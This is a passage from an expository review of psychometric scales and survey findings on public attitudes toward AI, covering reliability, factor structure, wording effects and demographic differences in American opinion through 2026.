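r = α / (k − (k − 1) × α)

The average correlation between the seven ethicality items is 0.615 / (7 − 6 × 0.615) = 0.615 / 3.31, or about 0.19. For the six objectivity items it is 0.783 / (6 − 5 × 0.783) = 0.783 / 2.085, or about 0.38, similar to either GAAIS subscale. The ethicality subscale is therefore less reliable even though it has one more item. Two typical ethicality items share less than 4% of their variance, so a person's answer to one is almost no help in predicting their answer to another.

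Adding items would raise alpha, but it would take about 16 items of this quality to match the reliability of the six-item objectivity subscale. Adding items also might not solve the problem, because a mean correlation of 0.19 can arise in more than one way. All seven items might be weak indicators of a single opinion, with every pair correlating at about 0.19. Or they might form a group of three and a group of four, with correlations of 0.43 within each group and zero between them. Nine of the 21 pairs would then be within a group, so the mean would be 9 × 0.43 / 21, or about 0.18.

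In the first of these cases, a single ethicality score is meaningful but noisy, so its correlations with other measures will be too low. In the second, the score adds up two unrelated opinions, perhaps one about whether anyone can be held responsible for a machine's decision and one about whether a machine can show compassion. A person with strong views about responsibility and none about compassion would get the same score as a person with strong views only about compassion, although an appeal to a human judge might satisfy only one of them. Researchers cannot tell the two cases apart from alpha alone, so they have to look at the correlations between individual items or run a factor analysis.

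The low alpha for the ethicality subscale comes from one German-speaking sample of 260 people with a mean age of about 31, nearly half of them students. Alpha may be higher in other samples, but researchers who use the subscale should recalculate it and be wary of concluding from a weak correlation that moral beliefs do not matter.

One result from the same study does support keeping ethicality and objectivity apart. Some participants worked with a hiring algorithm that was biased against Turkish applicants. Those who noticed the bias were more doubtful that algorithms are impartial, with a mean objectivity score of 3.74 against 4.89 for those who missed it, a gap of about 0.88 standard deviations. The two groups hardly differed in their moral objections to algorithms, with mean ethicality scores of 5.05 and 5.15 (0.09 standard deviations). Low reliability can't explain the small ethicality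 gap, because it would have reduced a gap of 0.88 only to about 0.78. Participants filled in the ATAS after the task, so the result doesn't show whether noticing the bias changed their beliefs or their beliefs helped them notice it.

### Scales for aversion, mental shortcuts, moral agency and trust

Several other questionnaires that appear to measure the same thing as the ATAS have different targets, so a researcher who picks one for its title could easily choose the wrong predictor.

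Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) developed a questionnaire to measure algorithm aversion in *A dimensional exploration and scale development study of algorithm aversion*. About two thirds of the experiments and polls on aversion and appreciation had used American samples, so they started from interviews with Chinese users and posts on Chinese websites. They used grounded theory, which meant deriving their categories from this material instead of testing categories chosen in advance. The questionnaire has 22 items in five dimensions, which they named algorithm power gameplay, user lock-in, cognitive bias, recommendation preference and recommendation algorithm adoption.

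These are mostly the concerns of a customer dealing with an online platform. The scale could help a marketing researcher learn why shoppers resent a recommendation feed, but it would reveal little about whether they would accept an automated tax audit. A score alone cannot establish algorithm aversion in the usual sense either. The researcher also has to know how good the algorithm was, because it is sensible to avoid a bad one.

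Some people may trust a machine's decision without examining it because they assume that machines are objective and precise. Researchers call this mental shortcut the machine heuristic. *Machine heuristic* (2024) presents a scale for it, developed in three surveys. In the first, 270 people answered open-ended questions, and the researchers wrote items based on the answers and their own definition of the concept. They used a second survey, of 448 people, to find the dimensions behind the items and a third, of 411, to confirm them. Seven items measure how strongly a person holds the assumption. The scale also includes six sets of descriptive labels for machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex.

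The labels are formative indicators, meaning that together they make up the concept, much as income, education and occupation make up social class. Answers to ordinary questionnaire items should correlate, because the underlying belief is supposed to produce them. Formative indicators need not correlate, since a person can consider machines fair without considering them complex. Alpha is therefore not a suitable test of them, because it depends on how strongly the items correlate.

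The ATAS's ethicality score could be defended by treating its seven items as a checklist of separate moral objections. A low alpha would then not be a defect, and the total would show how much a person objects overall. But the choice of items would define the concept, so adding or dropping an objection would change what the score means. The total would still not show which objections a person holds.

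A machine heuristic score might help to predict who will trust a machine's decision at first sight, especially when they have little time or information. It is less suited to predicting who approves of machine decisions in principle, because "rigid" and "superfluous" are unflattering terms, and someone can believe the stereotype that machines are impartial without wanting to be judged by one.

Banks's 2019 Perceived Moral Agency Scale measures whether people see a machine as a moral agent, regardless of whether it is one. According to *Perceived Moral Agency Scale (PMA)*, a page in the HRI Scale Database's catalogue of questionnaires for human-robot interaction research, the ten items form two dimensions. Morality covers both reasoned and intuitive moral judgement. Dependency is how much people think the machine merely follows its programming or human control, so a high score on this dimension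 means little perceived agency.

The database gives the scale a quality rating of 85% because it passed 11 of 13 checks. It failed one because Banks had fewer than ten respondents for each item in the initial set, and the other because the paper did not report how strongly every item was related to the factors. The first shortcoming is common; the GAAIS had about three respondents per initial item and the AIAI about six.

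Banks designed the scale for humans as well as social machines, so a researcher could use it to compare how people see a human judge and an automated one. It would not measure whether people want either judge. Two people might agree that software has no moral understanding but disagree about an automated traffic court. One might reject the court for that reason, while the other accepts it because he doesn't think deciding who ran a red light requires moral understanding.

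Trust scales usually ask about one particular system. Larasati, De Liddo and Motta (2025), in *Human and AI Trust*, developed a 16-item questionnaire for people with no expertise in AI, using medical systems that predict cancer or other health risks. They complain that most researchers who adapt older trust questionnaires either don't validate them or run only one test. They drew their own items from the literature, an online survey and focus groups, had experts review them, and interviewed members of the public about how they understood each one. They then gave the questionnaire to respondents who had read a description of an AI system, repeated the survey, and tested the questionnaire's factor structure, reliability and validity.

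The theory behind it defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone or something that one may be unable to monitor or control. That definition fits a defendant or a job applicant quite well, but some of the content fits them less well. For example, an item on how well people understand the system begins "I know what will happen the next time I use the system". A patient or a doctor may use a system repeatedly, but a driver whose collision case goes before an automated court doesn't use the system in that sense and may encounter it only once.

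Larasati and colleagues stress that an attitude of trust does not always lead to trusting behaviour, and that researchers should measure the two separately. Their instrument could measure whether people trust a system after reading about it, so it is more useful for measuring acceptance than for predicting it. A researcher who wants to know whether prior attitudes predict trust in a verdict has to use something like the ATAS first and a trust scale afterwards.

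### Sorting people instead of scoring them

All these questionnaires score people on one or more scales. This works poorly if people hold different kinds of views and give the same answer for incompatible reasons. In *Perspectives about artificial moral agents*, Martinho, Poulsen and colleagues (2021) studied scholars who had published on the ethics of AI. They looked for the main outlooks on artificial moral agents, which are systems with some capacity for moral reasoning, without assuming that these outlooks differed only in how favourable they were.

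The study used Q-methodology. It drew 203 statements from 44 scientific and 17 popular articles and cut them to 45, which covered whether to develop machines that make decisions, how to design them, whether they could be moral agents and what might happen in the future. Fifty scholars sorted the statements into a grid with columns from −5 (disagree most) to +5 (agree most). The grid had many places in the middle and few at the ends, so the scholars had to decide which statements mattered most to them. They also commented on the statements they put in the outermost columns.

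Q-methodology groups people who arrange the statements in a similar order, whereas ordinary factor analysis groups items whose ratings correlate across people. Each factor represents a group of scholars whose arrangements correlate highly. Everyone fills the same grid, so everyone has the same average rating. This removes the effect of a tendency to agree with everything, which could distort the ATAS subscales, but it also removes information about how favourable each participant is overall.

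The researchers settled on five outlooks:

- Moral machines are unavoidable and worth building, and will improve our understanding of morality.
- Machines don't need moral reasoning of their own if people verify that they are transparent, accountable and predictable.
- Machines need human values and should remain uncertain about morality, because a powerful machine that is indifferent to human values could threaten humanity's existence.
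- Machines cannot be moral agents, because they lack human understanding and free will.
- Machines will be better moral agents than humans, because they reason logically and are free of emotional turmoil.

The second and fourth groups show most clearly what a scale would miss. Both agreed most strongly that ethics cannot be reduced to an algorithm and that machines are far from replacing human judgement in difficult moral situations, and disagreed most strongly that human and artificial moral agency are alike and that machines will inevitably become full ethical agents. The two groups would look almost identical on a questionnaire made up of such statements. But the second group's other top-rated statement was about verification, while the fourth group's was that computers lack the conceptual understanding to make moral assessments. Better auditing might persuade a member of the second group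 to accept a machine in some morally sensitive role, but it would not address the fourth group's objection.

The first and third groups both rejected the idea that building moral machines is impermissible and denied that moral agency requires free will. But the first group wanted machines to be sure of their moral judgements, while the third thought that a machine certain of the wrong principles could behave arbitrarily badly. A favourability scale would not normally include a question about how certain machines should be.

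The number of outlooks was partly a matter of judgement, as it is in ordinary factor analysis. Martinho and colleagues chose the smallest number that gave every group at least three clear representatives and only one group exactly three. The five groups had 13, 9, 8, 9 and 3 clear representatives, and the group with 3 was the one that expects machines to be morally superior. The other eight of the fifty scholars did not clearly represent any group.

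These numbers do not measure how common each outlook is. The researchers invited 277 scholars and 18% took part, probably including many with strong opinions. Such a sample is acceptable in Q-methodology, which is used to discover which outlooks exist, and Martinho and colleagues make no claim about prevalence. The study ran in 2020, before the public had chatbots to ask for moral advice, and ethicists may distinguish positions that most people have never considered. To use the outlooks to predict acceptance, a researcher would first need to check whether laypeople hold them, then assign each person to one and compare how the groups respond to actual machine decisions.

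## How much does a score depend on the questionnaire?

One person can get quite different scores from two questionnaires. When Arees and colleagues gave 644 Spanish adults both the GAAIS and the five-item ATAI, the overall scores correlated at 0.77. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 22 of every 100 people who are above average on one questionnaire are below average on the other. Some of these reversals are due to random error. Others may arise because the questionnaires divide attitudes differently or make people think of different machines. Even on a single questionnaire, two people can reach the same score for incompatible reasons, and groups are harder to compare because an item may not work the same way for everyone.

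### One dimension or two?

The GAAIS scores hopes and worries separately, and Schepman and Rodway advise against averaging them. Stein and colleagues, who built the ATTARI-12, argue that the two subscales cover opposite ends of one spectrum. If so, a single score is enough, but otherwise it hides the difference between ambivalent and undecided people.

Both groups tested their view with confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers specify in advance which items belong to which dimension, then check how closely that model reproduces the correlations between the answers. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI). A perfect fit is 1, and many researchers want at least 0.90.

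Schepman and Rodway tested two British samples, of 304 and 300 people. A model with separate positive and negative factors had a CFI of 0.987 in the first sample and 0.998 in the second, and a one-factor model fitted much worse in both. The two subscales correlated at 0.40 and 0.48, or about 0.5 and 0.6 after correcting for random error. If they measured opposite ends of one spectrum, the corrected correlations should be close to 1 after reverse-coding.

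The Spanish data also fit a one-factor model poorly, with a CFI of only 0.630. A two-factor model fit better, with a CFI of 0.851, which rose to 0.926 after Arees and colleagues dropped four weak items and allowed for similarities within three pairs of the remaining items. Alpha for the total score was still 0.85, but alpha can't show how many dimensions a questionnaire measures.

A plain one-factor model fit the ATTARI-12 poorly too, with a CFI of 0.85. Stein and colleagues added factors for the components of an attitude (thoughts, feelings and intentions), but this raised the CFI only to 0.89. They then kept the general factor and added a second one for the six unfavourable statements, which raised the CFI to 0.98. The general factor accounted for 79% of the explained variance and the added factor for 21%. They interpreted the added factor as an effect of wording and concluded that the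 scale essentially measures one attitude.

Both sides found that one factor was not enough, but they disagree about what the additional factors represent. A wording effect can produce two factors from a single attitude. Suppose the attitude alone would make any two items correlate at 0.35, but some people tend to agree with whatever they read. This tendency might add 0.10 to the correlation between two items worded in the same direction. After reverse-coding, it would subtract 0.10 from the correlation between a favourable and an unfavourable item. Items would then correlate at 0.45 if worded in the same direction and 0.25 if worded in opposite directions. A factor analysis would find two factors correlated at 0.25 / 0.45, or about 0.56, which is close to the corrected figures for the GAAIS.

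Arees and colleagues acknowledge that their negative factor could be an artefact of this kind, which they couldn't rule out. Every GAAIS item about a benefit is favourable and every item about a harm is unfavourable, so researchers can't separate the effects of topic and wording. The ATTARI-12 has the same problem, because a factor shared by its unfavourable statements could reflect real worries as well as a response habit. A better test would include items such as "AI will bring few benefits" and "AI poses little danger". If answers about benefits went together regardless of wording, and answers about dangers did too, the two dimensions would be real.

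Wording alone probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the questionnaires. The published factor loadings, which show how strongly each item is related to each factor, imply that the favourable and unfavourable halves of the ATTARI-12 correlate at about 0.76 once random error is removed, well above the corrected figures for the GAAIS. This is likely due in part to content. The ATTARI-12 has equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable statements about thoughts, feelings and intentions. The GAAIS has favourable items about economic opportunities and unfavourable items about spying, and a person can consistently believe that AI creates opportunities and makes spying easier. The samples also differed, since the ATTARI-12 respondents were American. Each position may therefore be roughly right about its own questionnaire.

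The case for two dimensions is stronger if hopes and worries relate differently to other variables. In the second British sample, age, gender, education and computer expertise together accounted for 14% of the variance in positive scores but less than 3% in negative scores. Even this difference could partly be due to wording. Agreeing with every item raises the positive score and lowers the negative one, so if a group is both keener on AI and more inclined to agree, both tendencies raise its positive score but they partly cancel out in its negative score.

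Arees and colleagues argue for measuring several dimensions of attitude, using the example of a person who believes AI is useful, fears it and doesn't want to use it in daily life. These attitudes are compatible and don't have to be reduced to an average. Rózsa, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, also favour a multidimensional approach after adapting the questionnaire for Hungary. *Assessing the Psychometric Properties of Two Instruments Measuring Attitudes Towards AI* (2026) compares the GAAIS and the ATAI in 1,076 Australian adults and supports the original two factors in each. But both questionnaires put favourable items on one subscale and unfavourable items on the other, so their agreement doesn't rule out an effect of item wording.

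Trust researchers have had the same argument. The most widely used trust questionnaire in studies of people and AI has seven favourable items and five unfavourable ones, and its developers treated trust and distrust as opposites. In *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025), 1,485 participants observed interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and rated their trust. A model with one factor fitted the ratings poorly, while a model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted acceptably. The theory behind the split is that trust involves calm confidence and encourages people to take a risk, whereas distrust involves fear or suspicion and leads them to protect themselves. A driver with no opinion of an automated court might feel little of either. However, all the distrust items are unfavourable, so the split may again come from how the items are worded.

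A single score can also leave out fear, as the AIAS-4 does. In the scale's Greek validation, *Κλίμακα "Artificial Intelligence Attitude Scale"* (2025), its correlation with a fear scale was only −0.16 and not statistically significant (p = 0.102). A study using only the AIAS-4 could easily miss an effect of fear on acceptance. Measuring hopes and worries separately is safer for prediction, because a researcher can combine two scores later but can't recover them from a total.

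### What do people picture when they read "AI"?

Even a questionnaire that measures the right dimensions may leave respondents to decide what they are evaluating. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) tested whether the name of a decision system changes how people judge it.

In their first experiment, 397 mostly British adults each saw one of ten terms, with no description of the system behind it. The term accounted for 44% of the variance in how familiar the system seemed and 18% of the variance in how competent it seemed. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average competence rating was 4.10 for a "computer program", 4.01 for "artificial intelligence", 3.74 for an "algorithm" and 3.44 for a "sophisticated statistical model".

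The same people then compared the system with a human on 13 tasks, including predicting reoffending and evaluating job interviews. Their ratings did not differ significantly by term but differed greatly by task. Ratings for diagnosing mental illness were 1.7 points lower than for identifying faces, on a five-point scale. Langer and colleagues suggest that when people explicitly compare a system with a human, they may read every term as "not a human". Participants also answered a version of the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale with the assigned term in place of "robot". The paper doesn't report the results, which would have shown directly how the term affects an attitude score.

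The second experiment measured the perceived fairness of one decision-maker and trust in its work. It had 622 participants, who read about a worker called Chris. In one version, the system assigned him to check a part of a factory machine, using data on past breakdowns. In the other, it evaluated his performance in a customer service centre by analysing the content and tone of his calls. The text was the same for everyone who read a given version, except that it named one of six kinds of system or a human manager as the decision-maker. Participants rated fairness and trust from 1 to 7, with these average results:

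| Decision-maker | Fairness of evaluating Chris | Trust in the evaluation | Fairness of assigning work | Trust in the assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 5.80 | 4.61 | 5.96 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.05 | 3.67 | 5.56 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.06 | 5.73 | 4.73 |
| Automated system | 3.41 | 2.77 | 5.89 | 4.86 |
| Robot | 3.38 | 3.04 | 5.67 | 5.14 |
| Computer program | 3.15 | 2.66 | 5.91 | 5.28 |
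| Artificial intelligence | 3.00 | 2.48 | 5.62 | 4.94 |

When the system evaluated Chris, participants rated an "algorithm" 0.74 points fairer than "artificial intelligence" and trusted it 0.58 points more. Both differences were nearly half a standard deviation. Ratings for "computer program" and "artificial intelligence" hardly differed. These estimates are imprecise because each group had only 40 to 48 people, and the true difference in fairness between "algorithm" and "artificial intelligence" could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.4 points. People in the first experiment had considered AI more competent than an algorithm, so participants probably didn't trust AI less because it sounded less capable.

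The ranking of the terms by trust changed with the task, so no simple correction would make studies that use different terms comparable. Of the six systems, participants trusted the "statistical model" most to evaluate Chris and least to assign him work. The term also affected whether the experiment replicated an earlier one by Min Kyung Lee, who had found no significant difference in trust between an algorithm and a manager assigning work. Langer and colleagues also found no significant difference when the system was called a "computer program" or a "robot", but participants trusted it significantly less than the manager when it was called any of the other four terms, including Lee's own "algorithm".

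The terms had no significant effect on a seven-item measure of procedural justice. Langer and colleagues suggest that differences on single items may cancel out when the items are averaged. It may also be because three of the seven items are about whether Chris could express his views, influence the decision or appeal against it, and respondents can't tell that from the system's name. The task mattered more than the name. Fairness ratings for "artificial intelligence" were 2.62 points higher when it assigned work than when it evaluated Chris, while the largest difference between any two systems on the same task was 1.05.

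These experiments took place before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the numbers for "artificial intelligence" may be out of date. Schepman and Rodway acknowledge that GAAIS respondents may have different applications in mind. The scale's instructions describe AI as "devices", which can be computers, robots or other hardware, possibly with sensors or cameras. That description doesn't suggest a chatbot, but someone who uses one every day may think of it anyway. Scores could therefore change because people picture something new, even if their opinion of each kind of system stays the same.

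People can rate AI in general differently from specific uses of it. In *Attitudes, experiences, and usage intentions of artificial intelligence*, Gnambs, Stein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,098 German adults about AI in work, healthcare and education, and about six applications in each area. On a scale from 0 to 4, employed respondents' average attitude toward AI at work was 2.38, but their average for the work applications, which included tools for selecting employees, was 2.07 (d = 0.63). In healthcare and education, the general and specific ratings hardly differed. The specific ratings used a different answer format, but that can't fully explain the gap for work, because the same was true in healthcare and education. No more than about 21% of respondents had experience with any one application, so most were judging things they had not used.

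Scores also depend on whether the questionnaire asks about thoughts or feelings. Across the three areas, the Germans averaged 2.81 when asked what they thought of AI and 2.33 when asked how they felt about it.

Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications using the trust questionnaire change its items, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". The ratings of Chris's treatment suggest that even this substitution could change the scores.

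### Comparing groups and languages

A difference between two groups' average scores may come from the items instead of the attitudes. Suppose office workers and care workers are equally favourable to AI, and both rate the GAAIS statement "I would like to use Artificial Intelligence in my own job". Care workers may give lower ratings because they see little that AI could do in their work. In the usual model, the expected answer to an item is:

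expected answer = intercept + loading × attitude

An item's intercept is the answer expected from someone whose attitude is at the zero point of the scale, and its loading is how much the answer rises with each unit of attitude. If one item's intercept is 3.0 for office workers and 2.6 for care workers, the care workers' average on a four-item scale will be 0.1 lower even though their attitudes are the same. On a twelve-item scale, the same item would lower their average by only about 0.03, so a faulty item distorts scores more on a short scale.

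Measurement invariance means that a scale works the same way in both groups, and researchers test it in four steps. At the configural level, the same items belong to the same factors. At the metric level, the loadings are also equal, so researchers can compare how strongly attitudes relate to something else, such as acceptance. At the scalar level, the intercepts are equal too, so researchers can also compare averages. At the strict level, the amount of random error in each item is also the same. After adding each restriction, researchers check how much worse the model fits. A common rule is that the CFI should not drop by more than 0.01.

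The Spanish GAAIS passed all four tests of measurement invariance between men and women. The CFI was 0.947 at the configural level, 0.951 at the metric, 0.944 at the scalar and 0.946 at the strict, so the largest drop was 0.007. Arees and colleagues conclude that men's and women's scores can validly be compared. The result applies to the 16 remaining items and to a sample recruited mainly through social networks, and it doesn't show that Spanish scores are comparable with British ones.

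The Spanish version leaves out four items, including one about organisations using AI unethically and one about AI making many errors. Both matter for judging a machine that makes decisions about people. The item about errors was the weakest in both British samples, but Schepman and Rodway kept it because it concerns whether people can rely on AI. Removing items can change a score even when the answers stay the same. On the negative subscale, where a higher score means fewer worries, the first British sample averaged 3.10. Scoring the same answers with only the six items in the Spanish version gives 3.19.

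Comparisons between countries are harder still, because an accurate translation can still make an item easier or harder to agree with. Talik (2025), in *Measurement invariance of the artificial intelligence attitude scale (AIAS-4)*, compared Polish, British and American respondents. The four items formed one factor in all three countries, but only some of the loadings were equal, and the scale did not reach scalar invariance. If Poles average higher than Americans on the AIAS-4, they may like AI more, or people with the same attitude may choose different numbers in Polish and English.

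Differences in experience may create the same problem within a country. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may understand an item about trusting it differently from someone who has only read about it. AlShakhsi and colleagues tested this for the Chinese scales of attitudes toward large language models, and all four levels of invariance held between light and heavy users. A difference in the two groups' average scores is therefore more likely to reflect a real difference in attitudes. Such a difference can still be hard to detect, because alpha was as low as 0.54 for the two-item acceptance subscale.

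### Random error

The low reliability of short scales such as the ATAI weakens their correlations with acceptance, and error in the measure of acceptance weakens them further. The formula for this attenuation is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

The ethicality subscale of the ATAS, for example, had an alpha of 0.615 in the simulated hiring task. Suppose its true correlation with acceptance is 0.40, and the measure of acceptance has a reliability of 0.70. The expected observed correlation is 0.40 × √(0.615 × 0.70) = 0.40 × 0.656, or about 0.26. Moral objections would then appear to account for about 7% of the variance in acceptance instead of 16%.

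Differences in reliability can also distort a comparison between two predictors. Arees and colleagues cite a review of 19 studies in which the positive subscale of the GAAIS had an average alpha of 0.863. If this subscale had the same true correlation of 0.40 with acceptance, the observed correlation would be about 0.31. A researcher who compared 0.31 with 0.26 might conclude that a general liking for AI matters more than moral beliefs about algorithms, although their true correlations with acceptance are equal in this example.

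Dividing by the same square root, as with the ATTARI-12's retest correlation, recovers the 0.40 but also increases the uncertainty. In a sample of 260, the size of the hiring study, an observed correlation of 0.26 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.14 to 0.37. After correction, the interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.56. It would be wider still if it accounted for the uncertainty in the reliabilities, which are also estimates.

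Gnambs and colleagues corrected for measurement error in their analysis of the German survey, where reliabilities for the answers about specific applications ranged from 0.58 to 0.76. They drew 100 plausible values for each person, each consistent with that person's answers, and used these instead of a single score to estimate effects. The values varied more when a person's answers left more doubt about their attitude.

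None of these corrections removes a wording effect, because a habit of agreeing is consistent and so raises alpha as a reliable attitude would. The ATTARI-12 had an alpha of 0.93 in its American sample, but Stein and colleagues estimated that the general attitude accounted for only about 83% of the variance in total scores. Wording can also make a correlation too high. If a questionnaire and a measure of acceptance both consist of favourable statements, people who agree with everything will score high on both. A habit that accounts for 10% of the variance in each measure would add 0.10 to their correlation, enough to raise it from 0.26 to 0.36.

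## How do attitudes differ by age, gender, education, politics and country?

Averaging the answers of several thousand people removes most random error, so large surveys can detect small differences between groups. Averaging doesn't remove the effects of question wording, which matter more in national surveys because these usually ask one or two questions about AI instead of using a full scale.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys that recruited people at random. In all five, more people were negative about AI than positive, but the share of positive answers depended on the answer options. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 34% expected AI to do more good than harm and 55% expected the reverse. Only 9% of Pew Research Center's respondents felt more excited than concerned, partly because 37% chose the middle answer.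 Comparisons between groups are therefore most reliable when everyone has answered the same question in the same survey.

### The American trend since 2021

Pew asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 37% were more concerned than excited in 2021 and 38% in 2022. This share rose to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18% in 2021 to 9% in June 2026. The 2026 survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points (Pew Research Center, 2026), so the small changes since 2023 could be due to chance.

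The wording of the question changed after 2021, though the answer options stayed the same. As Roser notes, the 2021 version began with a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs". Later rounds refer simply to artificial intelligence. Concern rose by only one point when the wording changed and by 14 points a year later, so the new wording probably didn't cause most of the rise.

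ChatGPT is a more likely cause because OpenAI released it at the end of November 2022, but it may also have changed what people picture when they read "AI". In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report that about three in ten Americans now think first of chatbots and about one in ten think first of robots and science fiction. Pew had not asked this before, so it has no answers from 2021 for comparison.

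Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% to 71%, and the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% to 67%. Figures on chatbot use are harder to compare because in 2024 Pew asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had ever used one, and in 2026 it dropped that filter and changed the wording.

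### Age

Older people have usually been less favourable to AI. Stein and colleagues summarise earlier studies that found this, and they found the same among 298 Americans who completed the ATTARI-12. In Pew's surveys, however, most of the age difference has disappeared. The table gives the percentage in each age group who were more concerned than excited about AI.

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
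|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

The national figure has been flat since 2023 because changes in different age groups offset each other. Concern rose by 13 points among people under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. The margin of error is wider for a single age group than for the whole sample, so the exact order of the groups in 2026 is uncertain. However, the rise among young adults is too large to be due to chance.

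Three common explanations for age differences are ageing, generation and familiarity. Ageing is too slow to explain this change in concern. In 2021, people in their 30s and 40s were only 3 points more concerned than people under 30, so growing five years older should have had little effect.

The arrival of a new generation is also unlikely to explain the whole increase. About five in twelve of the people under 30 in 2026 had been too young for the 2021 survey. If the other seven in twelve had kept their 2021 views, and 31% of them were still more concerned than excited, 89% of the newcomers would have had to be more concerned than excited to bring the group to 55%. It is much more likely that many people changed their minds.

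Younger adults use chatbots more than older adults but are more pessimistic about AI's effect on society, so familiarity does not seem to be the main influence on attitudes. In February 2026, 66% of people under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. Yet 48% of the younger group expected AI to affect society negatively over the next 20 years, compared with 35% of the older group. Among Americans as a whole, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely than those who had heard a little to expect a positive effect on their own lives (29% against 17%) and less likely to be unsure (12% against 24%), but 31% of both groups expected a negative effect.

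The remaining possibility is that events since 2021 have affected young adults differently. The share of people under 30 who think AI will reduce the number of jobs has risen from 61% in 2024 to 73% now, while the share among people aged 65 and over has risen from 58% to 63%. Worry about jobs may therefore have caused some of the increase, though the fact that two trends rose together doesn't prove it. More surveys can't fully separate the effects of ageing, generation and events, because a person's age always equals the survey year minus their year of birth. Researchers have to assume something about at least one of the three.

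The age difference also depends on the question. People aged 65 and over were the most concerned group in June 2026, but in February they were the least likely to expect a negative effect on society. One reason is that the February question let people say they were not sure, and 21% of the oldest group did, compared with 8% of the youngest. Among those who gave an opinion, 52% of people under 30 and 44% of those 65 and over expected a negative effect. The two groups differ by only about 0.16 standard deviations when negative answers are scored as 1, mixed as 2 and positive as 3.

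### Gender

Women tend to be less favourable to AI than men. In the February survey of 5,119 American adults, 17% of women and 29% of men expected AI to affect them positively, while 33% of women and 27% of men expected a negative effect. On the same three-point scoring, the gap is about 0.29 standard deviations for expected effects both on oneself and on society. Gottfried and colleagues note that surveys of teenagers and of AI experts show the same pattern.

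Small studies can miss a gap of this size. Stein and colleagues predicted that women and older people would score lower on the ATTARI-12, but reported only age as a demographic predictor. If half of their 298 respondents were women and half were men, a true gap of 0.29 would fail to reach statistical significance about 30% of the time.

Whether a person uses chatbots at all explains very little of the gender gap in attitudes. *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI*, a 2025 meta-analysis by Nicholas Otis and colleagues, found that women were roughly 20% less likely than men to use generative AI, according to The Daily Free Press. But in the United States, women are now almost as likely as men to use chatbots (47% against 50%), according to *The Gender Gap in AI* (Park, 2026), and they remain more sceptical. Men are still more likely to use chatbots daily (27% against 20%), so frequency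 of use may explain a little more of the gap.

Knowledge probably explains only a small part of the gender gap too. In the February survey, 55% of men and 41% of women had heard a lot about AI. People who had heard a lot were 12 points more likely than those who had heard a little to expect a positive effect on themselves. Multiplying these two differences (0.14 × 12) suggests that knowledge accounts for about 1.7 points of the 12-point gender gap. This estimate is rough because hearing a lot about AI isn't the same as understanding it, and men may rate their own knowledge more generously.

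Risk has more support as an explanation for why women are more sceptical of AI. Beatrice Magistro, R. Michael Alvarez and colleagues surveyed about 3,000 people in the United States and Canada. According to Caltech's *New study examines gender differences in perceptions of artificial intelligence risk*, differences in people's attitudes to risk and exposure to it help to explain the gap. Northeastern University's *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026) reports that women were more sceptical than men of AI at work only when its economic outcome was uncertain. If women disliked AI in general, the gap would also have appeared when the outcome was certain.

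A person's general willingness to take risks is separate from their opinion of AI, so it can help explain that opinion. The perceived risk of AI, however, is already part of the attitude. Holding it constant will shrink the gender gap partly because men and women with the same fears about AI are bound to have similar attitudes toward it.

### Education, income and ethnicity

Stein and colleagues note that earlier studies have usually found more concern among people with less education. Pew's February survey shows a similar pattern for income, which tends to rise with education. Among upper-income Americans, 34% expected AI to affect them positively and 24% negatively, compared with 17% and 32% among lower-income Americans. This income gap is about 0.40 standard deviations, larger than the gender gap. For expected effects on society, the income gap is about 0.28 standard deviations.

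Upper-income Americans also use chatbots more (66% against 41%) and are less likely to be unsure how AI will affect them (11% against 27%). They may have more to gain from AI too, so the survey doesn't show whether experience or self-interest produces the difference.

Education doesn't reduce every worry about AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 Americans, described in da Costa's *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans*, about half of college graduates used AI regularly, but graduates were also the most worried about losing jobs to it. Someone who writes reports for a living may find a chatbot useful and threatening for the same reason. A single attitude score could therefore rise or fall with education, depending on how many of its items are about jobs.

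The largest of these differences in Pew's survey is between ethnic groups. Asian Americans were about twice as likely to expect a positive effect on themselves as a negative one (41% against 20%), while more White Americans expected a negative effect (33%) than a positive one (21%). The two groups differed by about 0.48 standard deviations. Asian Americans remained more optimistic when Gottfried and colleagues accounted for gender, age, income and education. The Asian adults surveyed all spoke English, so they may not represent recent immigrants.

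### Politics

In the United States, Republicans were more concerned about AI than Democrats in 2023, but within three years Democrats had become the more concerned party. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. Among Republicans, it fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in 2025. Roser reports that by June 2026 the shares were 56% for Democrats and 49% for Republicans.

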